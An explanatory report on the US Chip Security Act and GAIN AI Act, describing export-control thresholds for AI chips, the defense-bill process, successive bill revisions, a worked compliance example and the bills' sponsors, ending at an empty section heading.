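# The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act: Location Checks and Domestic Priority for AI Chips in the US Congress

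## Chip export controls and the annual defense bill

The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act are bipartisan bills of 2025 that would tighten American control over the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have put American buyers ahead of buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In early December 2026, neither was law. Congressional leaders had agreed to write the Chip Security Act into that year's defense bill, according to unnamed people quoted in *Congress Moves Toward Tightening Restrictions on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026), in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. The GAIN AI Act had been dropped from the previous year's defense bill, and its sponsor, Senator Jim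 Banks of Indiana, was now promoting a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### Why and how Washington controls AI chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, suit this work well. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, sells data center versions with very fast memory. The same chips can be used for search engines or weapons research. When the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it argued that the Chinese military could use such computing power to design weapons and speed up its planning, and that the Chinese state could use it for surveillance.

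Chips are also easier to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms and data cross borders easily, but chips must be made and shipped, and very few firms can make the best ones. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produced over 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper concludes, however, that controls can delay Chinese developers but not stop them. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that built competitive models with a mix of older, imported and smuggled chips.

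The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export control rules. It keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive product a code. It also decides licence applications, investigates violations and sends officers abroad to check that a product is still with its approved buyer. The rules apply outside the United States too. They cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan to an American design, and a resale from one foreign country to another can need permission. CSIS considers the bureau too small for this task.

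An export licence is government permission to send a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The exporter files an application that names the product, quantity, buyer, end user and intended use. BIS passes it to the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of interagency committees and can in principle reach the president.

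Whether BIS grants a license depends largely on the review policy it has set for the destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start out expecting to deny the application, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts and may attach conditions. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

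### How the rules measure a chip

Two codes on the Commerce Control List matter here. Code 3A090 covers the chips themselves. Code 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain them, which is important in practice because most AI chips travel inside servers. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

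MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers' data sheets count that as two operations, so anyone using their figures can leave out the 2 in the formula and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just for working with shorter, less precise numbers. If formats give different results, the highest one counts.

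In October 2023, BIS revised the rules and set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. It also added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips that each stayed under the limit. For data-center chips, a lower tier of control began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

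Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market around these thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under 2,400, and its area is 814 square millimeters, which makes its density about 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 therefore didn't need a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration imposed a separate licence requirement on it.

The H20 also shows a weakness of TPP, which does not account for memory. When a chip is running a model to answer users' questions rather than training a new one, it often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. For that work, the H20 is much closer to Nvidia's more powerful chips than its TPP suggests.

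| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Export status to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | Needs a licence; Washington reversed its 2025 restriction after about three months |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Washington allows sales case by case; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Barred |

The H200 is from the same generation as the H20, the one before Blackwell, but has six to seven times the H20's TPP. In January 2026 the administration moved the H200 to case-by-case review under a rule for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) that one condition was an adequate supply of the chip in the United States.

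In late 2026 Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" some chips, including the H200, to China, although it had government approval. The rules allow it to resume shipments.

The ban on Blackwell sales also rests on executive policy. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Trump has repeatedly said he favors keeping Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, out of China. But a president can change that policy without asking Congress, and in less than a year this administration had relaxed its position on both the H20 and the H200. Lawmakers who want a firmer restriction need a statute, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would provide one covering Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

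### Diversion

An export licence binds its parties but does not physically stop anyone from moving a chip. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user for which the exporter had no licence. Typically, a front company in a country with looser controls orders servers, takes delivery, and sends them on to China. CSIS names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key hubs. Estimates of the total number of diverted chips run to a million or more. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 addresses diversion, referring to products "illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

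The term does not cover two other ways a Chinese company can use American chips. An H200 that Nvidia sold to a Chinese buyer with BIS's approval is in China lawfully. A Chinese company can also rent computing power over the internet from a data center in another country. It never takes possession of a chip, so a location check would find the chip where it is supposed to be. The Commerce Department took a first step toward closing off that remote access only in November 2026.

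### Why chip bills ride on the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the US military each year and authorizes its spending, though separate appropriations bills supply the money. Sponsors of other bills want to attach them to the NDAA because it always becomes law; the fiscal 2026 version was the 65th in consecutive years. A standalone bill on chip exports needs scarce floor time in both chambers and usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. As part of the NDAA, it needs only the consent of the people who assemble the larger bill. The *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA, from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that other committees' legislation frequently enters the bill for this reason. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages.

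Work on the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), begins in the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Each drafts its own text and amends it in a session called a markup, normally in the spring or early summer. Export controls belong to other committees, chiefly House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which gives those committees a first chance to object. If a member of House Armed Services offers an amendment on another committee's subject, the member typically has to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it, according to a Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process.

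Each chamber may then amend its bill on the floor. In the House, a special rule determines which amendments members may offer, sometimes hundreds of them. The Senate works largely by unanimous consent, so a single senator can hold things up, and the bill's floor managers often gather amendments that nobody opposes into a manager's package for the chamber to adopt together. A place in the package does not guarantee a vote. In September 2024 the Senate managers filed one that held 93 amendments, but the Senate never passed its own version of the bill that year. The package still served as a basis for the talks with the House, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) records. Its later status reports, *FY2026 NDAA* and *FY2027 NDAA*, supply most of the remaining dates here:

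| Step | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes its version | June 14, 2024 (217–199) | September 10, 2025 (231–196) | July 22, 2026 (216–212) |
| Senate passes its version | Did not | October 9, 2025 (77–20) | Had not by mid-October |
| Negotiators publish final text | December 7, 2024 | December 8, 2025 | Expected in early December |
| House approves final text | December 11, 2024 (281–140) | December 10, 2025 (312–112) | |
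| Senate approves final text | December 18, 2024 (85–14) | December 17, 2025 (77–20) | |
| President signs | December 23, 2024 | December 18, 2025 | |

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed defense bill with a Senate committee text, the only Senate version available in mid-October 2026.

The Constitution requires both chambers to approve identical text, and a provision in only one chamber's bill is most at risk of being dropped while negotiators produce that text. Traditionally, a conference committee of members from both chambers does this work, but for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025 Congress appointed none, and the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiated the text themselves. They can drop a one-chamber provision without a separate vote, and the only public record may be an entry in the explanatory statement under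 "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted". The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had passed as part of its fiscal 2026 bill, was dropped at this stage. Informal negotiations can also help a provision's sponsor, because the rules that keep a conference committee from adding new matter do not apply to them.

Party leaders and the chairs of other committees also influence these talks from outside the Armed Services Committees. Party leaders control the floor schedule and can insist that a provision stay or go, while chairs can block text within their committees' jurisdiction. In 2026 one of those chairs was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who leads the Senate Banking Committee. On December 3 he signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah described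 him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

Once the final text is public, members have little time and almost no room to change it. The House voted four days after publication in 2024 and two days after in 2025. An opponent who has failed to remove a provision by then can oppose it only by voting against the whole defense bill. The pressure is greater in 2026 because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires.

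The president faces much the same choice. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending so badly that he will have to sign almost anything in the bill. Past vetoes support West only in part. Presidents vetoed the defense bills for fiscal 1979, 1989, 1996, 2008, 2016 and 2021, and Trump issued the last of these vetoes. A defense act became law every time, but Congress overrode the veto only in 2021. In the other years it passed a revised bill, so a sponsor can still lose a provision after a veto.

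The White House can also press negotiators more quietly before they publish their text, as it did in 2025 when it backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. The administration usually seeks its last changes while the two chambers reconcile their versions. The people who spoke to Al-Eqtisadiah said that the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act (a related bill on chipmaking equipment) had come through that stage by December 4, 2026 with only slight amendments.

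## What the two bills would require

The GAIN AI Act concerned who may buy a chip, while the Chip Security Act concerns what happens to the chip once it is abroad. Lawmakers rewrote both bills after introducing them, and some of the best-known objections are to wording that later versions dropped.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led it in the House. Huizenga's text of the *Chip Security Act* would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification for every covered chip. The chip would need a "chip security mechanism" before anyone exported it, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it to a new user within a foreign country.

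The Chip Security Act defines a mechanism broadly, as software, firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), hardware or a physical measure. It prescribes no method and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Commerce would therefore have to work with what chips could already do, rather than wait for a generation with a location feature designed in.

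The Chip Security Act would apply to chips under code 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, computers under 4A090, and two related codes for products that also fall under other entries on the list. It would require location verification whatever the destination, so servers bound for Germany and Malaysia alike would need it. The H20 would probably not have been covered, because it stays just under the limits for 3A090. Chips already in foreign data centers would not need verification until someone re-exported or transferred them.

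Exporters holding a licence or other authorization for a covered chip would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received "credible information" that the chip was at a different location, or with a different user, than the application stated. They would also have to report credible information about tampering, including attempts to disable or fool the location check. The bill does not specify how often anyone must check a chip's location, or who must do it.

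The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to verify a chip's ownership and location in whatever way it thought appropriate. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, and could make exporters supply the information. The bill sets no penalties of its own and authorizes no money for the extra work.

In a second stage, Commerce would have to study whether to require further mechanisms, within a year of enactment. The study would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing), and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. For each method, officials would have to estimate its cost, its effect on performance, its risk of introducing new security flaws, and what it would cost an adversary to defeat it on a large scale. If they judged a mechanism appropriate,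 Commerce would have to make it mandatory within two years of finishing the study.

*Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, attributes the longer timetable for this stage to the years chipmakers need to plan a new generation of chips. In Cotton's summary, the secretary of defense takes part in the study, while the House text assigns it to Commerce alone.

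The phrase "modify the functionality" is the closest the May text comes to mentioning a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The 180-day requirement covers only verification, so a chip could meet it even if no one could turn the chip off. But a kill switch and geofencing would both fit the description of what Commerce had to study, and Commerce would have had to mandate either one if it found it appropriate. Officials would have made that decision about a year after enactment.

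As a concession to exporters, the bill would require Commerce to review new mechanisms annually for three years and recommend where it could loosen controls on chips that carry approved ones. According to the bill's opening section, partner countries might then receive "streamlined and larger shipments". But that section is only a statement of opinion, and nothing in the bill obliges Commerce to act on its recommendations.

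### What the House committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). This version has longer deadlines and gives Commerce more discretion. Laiba Rehman's critique of the bill quotes the main changes. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the quoted provisions are clear enough to compare with the May text.

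The central requirement of the Chip Security Act's May 2025 version was that chips have a mechanism to verify their location. The committee's version would instead require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", and adds the qualification "to the maximum extent practicable". A chip licensed for one city in Malaysia but found in another would fail a location check, but not necessarily a check for diversion to China. Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement, about twice as long as in the May version, and would have to consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

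The definition of a mechanism still covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, but it now also lists examples. These include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site and ping-based verification, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, and Commerce would choose among them. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law by having auditors count servers, without requiring chipmakers to change their products.

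Some descriptions of the bill are therefore too strong. The day before the committee met, *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, a group that lobbies for hawkish foreign policy, told members that the bill would require chip manufacturers to implement "technical security measures". The committee's text allows for such a requirement but does not guarantee it.

Rehman's main complaint about the audits is that they would be "periodic". If a buyer knows when the auditors are coming, it can bring missing servers back for the day or hide evidence that they are gone, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. The wording does not forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could solve this problem in its rules, but it would not have to.

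The committee's text made the reporting duty both stricter and narrower. The May text required an exporter to report once it had credible information that something was wrong. The committee's text would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If a server stopped answering pings because its owner had taken it offline, the silence alone might not have counted as credible information under the May text, but it would eventually trigger a report under the committee's version. The duty is narrower because the exporter would no longer have to report every chip that had moved to an unapproved place or user, only diversion to particular countries and tampering.

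The committee's text made the second stage slower and optional. Commerce would have two years to finish its study of "enhanced" mechanisms and could then choose whether to require them, because the committee replaced "shall" in the May text with "may."

| | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanism required | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| What it must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
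| Reporting duty in force | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment, following public consultation |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due within 1 year | Due within 2 years |
| Further mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory within 2 years of the study | Commerce may require them within 2 years of the study |
| Government record of chips and their users | Optional | Optional |

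If the president signed the March version in late December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, compared with June 2027 under the original timetable. Enhanced mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could act sooner, and Rehman wants Americans to press it to do so.

Letting Commerce choose between audits and pings probably matters more than the extra six months, because the choice would determine how BIS learned about missing chips for as long as the rule lasted. With pings, a data center might report every day, rather than only when someone visits for an audit. If Commerce chose audits, the new law would mostly add to the visits that BIS officers already make to buyers abroad.

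### The GAIN AI Act's certification

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the defense bill. *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, in the Congressional Record (2025), would mainly require sellers to include a certification, or formal statement, in their export licence applications. The requirement would apply to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to certain countries that host embargoed countries' military or intelligence facilities.

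The seller would first have to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal. After deciding to make the foreign sale, it would publish the terms, including the price and quantity, and wait at least 15 business days. Any American company, university or other "United States person" could ask to buy some or all of the chips on those terms, and the seller would have to give that buyer priority over the foreign one.

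The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers. Finally, it would have to state that it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gave Americans.

Without the certification, BIS would have to deny the licence, and officials would have no discretion to approve it. This is stricter than the "presumption of denial" that John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, described in his letter to congressional leaders (Neuffer (2025)). If the certification were filed, BIS would still review the application under its ordinary policy for the destination and could deny it.

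The September amendment also declared that US policy should be to deny export licences for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to restrict exports of weaker chips for as long as Americans were waiting for them. But this declaration appears in a "sense of Congress" section, which has no legal force. The binding part of the amendment contains no ban based on a chip's power, and the later bills dropped the declaration. Under the GAIN AI Act alone, a company could have sold even a Blackwell chip to China if no American wanted it and BIS approved. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* correctly describes the bill as a right of first refusal and not an export ban.

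*House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*, written for the law firm Akin by Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2025), summarizes the text that the Senate passed in October 2025. The summary matches the September amendment on the certification, the exempt countries and the 90 days that BIS would have to write rules. Another law-firm summary, on Mondaq, also lists a promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their own home market. Neither the September amendment nor Akin's summary includes that promise. If the Senate-passed text included it, a chipmaker would have found it very hard to certify, since it would have had to vouch for its customer's future business.

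### The October and November revisions

Two weeks after the Senate vote, Banks said that new changes had kept the bill's intent and made it "stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). Representatives John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, then introduced a standalone version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on October 31. Banks, Warren, Cotton and three other senators introduced another, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on November 6. The new Senate bill kept the right of first refusal from the Senate-passed amendment but changed much of the rest, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the two had the same requirements.

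| | Senate amendment, September 2025 | House bill, October 31 | Senate bill, November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the new licence | Buyers in any country outside three exempt groups | Buyers located in a country of concern, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent company there | Same as the House bill |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Public notice | Must include price and quantity | Commerce decides what it must include | Need not reveal the customer, contract terms, delivery schedule or price |
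| Meaning of "backlog" | Undefined | Documented orders that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times | Same as the House bill |
| How far ahead the seller must look | No limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chips not meant for data centers | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | None | Yes | Yes |
| Rules due from BIS | 90 days after enactment | 120 days | 90 days |

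Several of these changes address objections in Neuffer's September letter. He warned that an American could block an export indefinitely just by "signaling an interest" in buying, and that the normal time needed to make a chip might count as a backlog. Both fears were reasonable because "backlog" was undefined. The later bills count only requests with a purchase order, a contract or a similar document that states the quantity, price and delivery time. An order becomes part of a backlog only if the seller has not filled it or will not be able to fill it within commercially standard lead times. An American who exercises the right of first refusal must take "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days.

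Neuffer also objected that sellers would have to publish confidential business information, and the September amendment did require them to publish prices and quantities. The November bill almost entirely removed this problem, but the House bill has no such protection.

The definitions still left room for argument. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that officials could too easily second-guess a company that said it "cannot reasonably foresee" a backlog, because a shortage often looks predictable in hindsight. It also points out that "commercially standard" lead times are open to dispute, and that a chip designer may run late because of problems at someone else's factory. The first objection is only partly fair, because the test in both bills is based on material information the seller knew, including what it told investors. But neither bill specifies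 how to treat a delay that was nobody's fault, so BIS would have had to settle that in its rules.

Banks's claim that the changes strengthened the bill is true of only some provisions. The new licence requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the September amendment had treated like any other buyer in their host countries. The later Senate bill also covered chips "functionally equivalent" to controlled ones. But the revisions removed most of the world from the new licensing system, exempted chips made for uses other than data centers, and gave sellers a much clearer standard to meet.

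### Were buyers in allied countries ever affected?

The September amendment had two layers. Its basic licence requirement covered exports to nearly the whole world, but exempted three groups of countries listed in the export regulations as A:4, A:5 and A:6. These groups include most close US allies, so a buyer in Japan or Britain would not have needed a new licence. Buyers elsewhere would have, including some in friendly states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neuffer put the number of newly affected countries at more than 140.

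The second layer, the right of first refusal, was much narrower. It applied only to arms-embargoed countries and "countries of concern", which the amendment defined as those that the director of national intelligence believed were hosting, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. A buyer in Saudi Arabia would have needed a licence, but American customers would not normally have had first claim on the chips. An intelligence assessment could, however, have moved a partner country into the restricted group.

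The October and November bills fixed both problems. They replaced the intelligence assessment with existing lists of restricted countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau, for a total of about two dozen according to Brookings. They also limited the new licence requirement to buyers connected with those countries. The requirement would no longer have applied to an ordinary German company, though it would have applied to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company.

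Every version would still have affected allies indirectly. To sell to China, a company would have had to certify that it was not giving "foreign persons" better prices or terms than it gave Americans, and that phrase is not limited to Chinese buyers. A seller that gave a Japanese customer a special discount might have lost its licence to sell to China, even though the Japanese sale itself would have been legal.

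### Which chips the GAIN AI Act covered

A chip could fall under the GAIN AI Act because of its computing power or the speed at which it moves data. Nvidia's H100 has the same computing power as the H200 but slower memory. Comparing the H100 with the H20 shows why the sponsors included both measures.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by its bit length. Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high as the one to use, based on a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and TPP ignores this shortcut. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the H100 about 989 trillion:

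H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 has the same area as the H20, so its performance density is about 19.4, against 2.9 for the H20.

| Test in the October and November bills | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | No (2,368) | Yes (15,824) |
| TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | No (TPP is 32 too low) | Yes |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | No (density is 2.9) | Yes |
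| Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second | Yes (about 4,000) | Yes (about 3,350) |

A chip needs to meet only one test. The H100 meets all four, while the H20 fails the computing power tests but meets the one for memory, where it is faster than the H100. Alternative tests cover the speed of connections between chips, and the sum of that speed and memory bandwidth. The September Senate amendment omitted the first test in the table, but this doesn't change whether either chip is covered. The House sponsors' proposal that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), included all four tests and also covered anything classified under 3A090 or 4A090, as the later bills do.

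The GAIN AI Act would have covered the H20, but the Chip Security Act as introduced probably would not have. If both bills had become law in those forms, Nvidia would have had to offer H20s to Americans before selling them to a Chinese company, but probably would not have had to verify where the chips went after the sale.

Neuffer objected that the September amendment would cover products that raised no security concern, such as chips for gaming consoles, and would "freeze" technical limits that were already out of date. The later bills addressed his first objection by excluding chips that are "not designed or marketed for data centers". They did less to keep the limits current. BIS could add new technical tests after 24 months under the House bill or 36 months under the Senate bill, but only Congress could raise or remove the existing limits as chips improved.

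### The exemption for trusted American companies

The October and November bills also included an exemption that the September amendment lacked. An American company that earned "trusted United States person" status could send covered chips to countries outside the restricted group without some of the licences that existing rules require, provided that it kept ownership and control of the chips. A large American cloud company could then equip its own data center in the Gulf without seeking BIS approval for each shipment, but it could not use the exemption to sell the chips to a local company.

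To qualify, a company would have to protect its chips from theft and diversion and either undergo regular audits or attest to its compliance. It could not place more than half of its total computing power, measured in TPP, outside the United States. Entities based mainly in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company. The Senate bill added a preference for buying from factories that support American chipmaking. It also excluded chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use, which would help cloud companies that develop their own AI chips.

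The two bills cite partly different sections of the export regulations for this exemption. The House bill waives the licence requirements in section 742.6, which contains the main rule for 3A090 chips, while the Senate bill refers to section 742.4. Negotiators would have had to resolve this difference, because the Senate wording might have left that rule in place.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company has 10,000 finished H200s, a Chinese order for all of them, and an unfilled order from an American university for 2,000 of the same chip. Under the November Senate bill, the company would have to proceed as follows.

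1. **Check whether the rule applies.** The H200 is a data center chip that exceeds the performance limits, and the buyer is in China, so the company needs a licence and a certification. The answer would be the same if the buyer were a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

2. **Deal with the university.** If the university has a purchase order and the company is late by normal industry standards, or knows that it will be, there is a backlog. The company then can't get a licence for any of the 10,000 chips. It ships 2,000 to the university, which leaves 8,000. If the university ordered only last month and chips normally take six months to arrive, there is no backlog yet, as long as the company can still deliver on time. Under the September amendment, the company could not safely have made this distinction.

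3. **Offer the rest to Americans.** The company publishes a notice and waits 15 business days, or three weeks. It does not have to name the Chinese buyer or reveal the price. Under the September amendment, it would have had to publish the price and quantity.

4. **Give American buyers preference.** A startup asks for 3,000 chips. It now has another 15 business days to take material steps toward the purchase, which BIS would define in its rules. If it does, 5,000 chips remain for China. If it stalls, those rules would say when the company could go ahead without it. And if several Americans together wanted more than 8,000 chips, the company would choose among them, because the bill does not let federal officials decide who gets priority.

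5. **Look a year ahead.** The company must be able to say, on the basis of what it knows, that exporting 5,000 chips will not cause a backlog or reduce important production capacity for American customers in the next 12 months. Its statements to investors count. Transformer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described "everything" as sold out on an earnings call, although Nvidia later said that chip sales and cloud rentals were separate matters. A remark of that kind could make this part of the certification hard to sign.

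6. **Compare prices.** The company checks that no foreign buyer is getting better terms than Americans. If the Chinese buyer has a bulk discount that the university did not receive, the company may have a problem. The bill makes no allowance for the size of an order, so it would depend on guidance from BIS.

7. **Apply for the licence.** The company certifies all of this and files its application for 5,000 chips. BIS can still refuse, and if the certification is missing, it must.

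These steps would add three to six weeks to an ordinary application, on top of the time needed to fill the university's order. The backlog rule would have a much larger effect. It applies regardless of the size of the American order, so a late order for 20 chips would block the Chinese sale as completely as one for 2,000. A company with plenty of stock could clear such orders quickly, but one whose products were always in short supply might never be able to sign the certification, in which case the priority rule would effectively ban its sales to China.

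The result is less certain if the two customers want different chips. Suppose the university is waiting for H100s while the Chinese company has ordered H20s. Nvidia has argued that its H20 sales do not affect its ability to supply other products. But under the November bill, a backlog also counts if it is for a "comparable" product that uses a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply, so the university's H100 order could block the H20 sale. BIS would have had to decide how similar two chips must be.

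## The case for the bills: China hawks, AI safety groups and cloud companies

The GAIN AI Act, which might block most chip sales to China, drew support from people who thought Nvidia should not be selling there at all and from people who mainly wanted American startups to get their chips sooner. The Chip Security Act also attracted some people who hoped to see more American chips sold abroad.

### The sponsors

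| | Chip Security Act | GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate sponsor | Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) | Jim Banks (R-Indiana) |
| Senate cosponsors | Include Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts), from February 2026 | Warren, Cotton, Chuck Schumer (D-New York), Dave McCormick (R-Pennsylvania), Chris Coons (D-Delaware) |
| House sponsor | Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) | John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) |
| Original House cosponsors | Bill Foster (D-Illinois), Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois), Rick Crawford (R-Arkansas), Ted Lieu (D-California), Darin LaHood (R-Illinois), Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) | Include Krishnamoorthi |

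Cotton, Warren, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi signed on to both bills. Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and Crawford chairs its House counterpart. Moolenaar leads the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where Krishnamoorthi was the senior Democrat in 2025. By February 2026 the Chip Security Act had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology. A month later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

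The House sponsors presented the Chip Security Act as a way to stop smuggling. In the House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), Moolenaar said that shell companies and smugglers were helping China's military and extending its surveillance. Huizenga worried that the United States would lose its technological advantage. Foster, a physicist who designed several chips before entering politics, said the technical tools already existed. Krishnamoorthi had sounded less certain while Foster was still drafting the bill, when Reuters quoted him calling location verification "one creative solution we should explore".

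Cotton talked about trade as well as security, saying in his office's announcement that the new measures would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The timing helps explain this. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) noted that the Trump administration had just rescinded a Biden-era rule on the worldwide flow of AI chips without announcing a replacement, and that Trump was touring the Middle East that week, announcing deals to send chips there. Location checks, unlike a cap on exports, were compatible with those deals.

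The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act argued that American buyers should be served first. Banks called it an "America-First right of first refusal" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025). Warren said that small businesses and startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants" (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). Moolenaar promised that no American company would ever queue behind a foreign adversary. Krishnamoorthi cited the needs of small businesses and also objected to equipping China's military and abetting its human rights abuses (both quoted in Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips*).

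Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, shared Banks and Warren's aim of meeting demand from American businesses, startups and universities before chips go abroad, according to Smith (2025) in *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*. Coons made a broader argument that month, when he and Cotton introduced a resolution, cosponsored by McCormick, on keeping American primacy in AI. He said the country's prosperity and safety depended on winning the AI race, according to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*. The resolution praised efforts to keep advanced chips from China and called for giving American companies priority.

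### The China hawks

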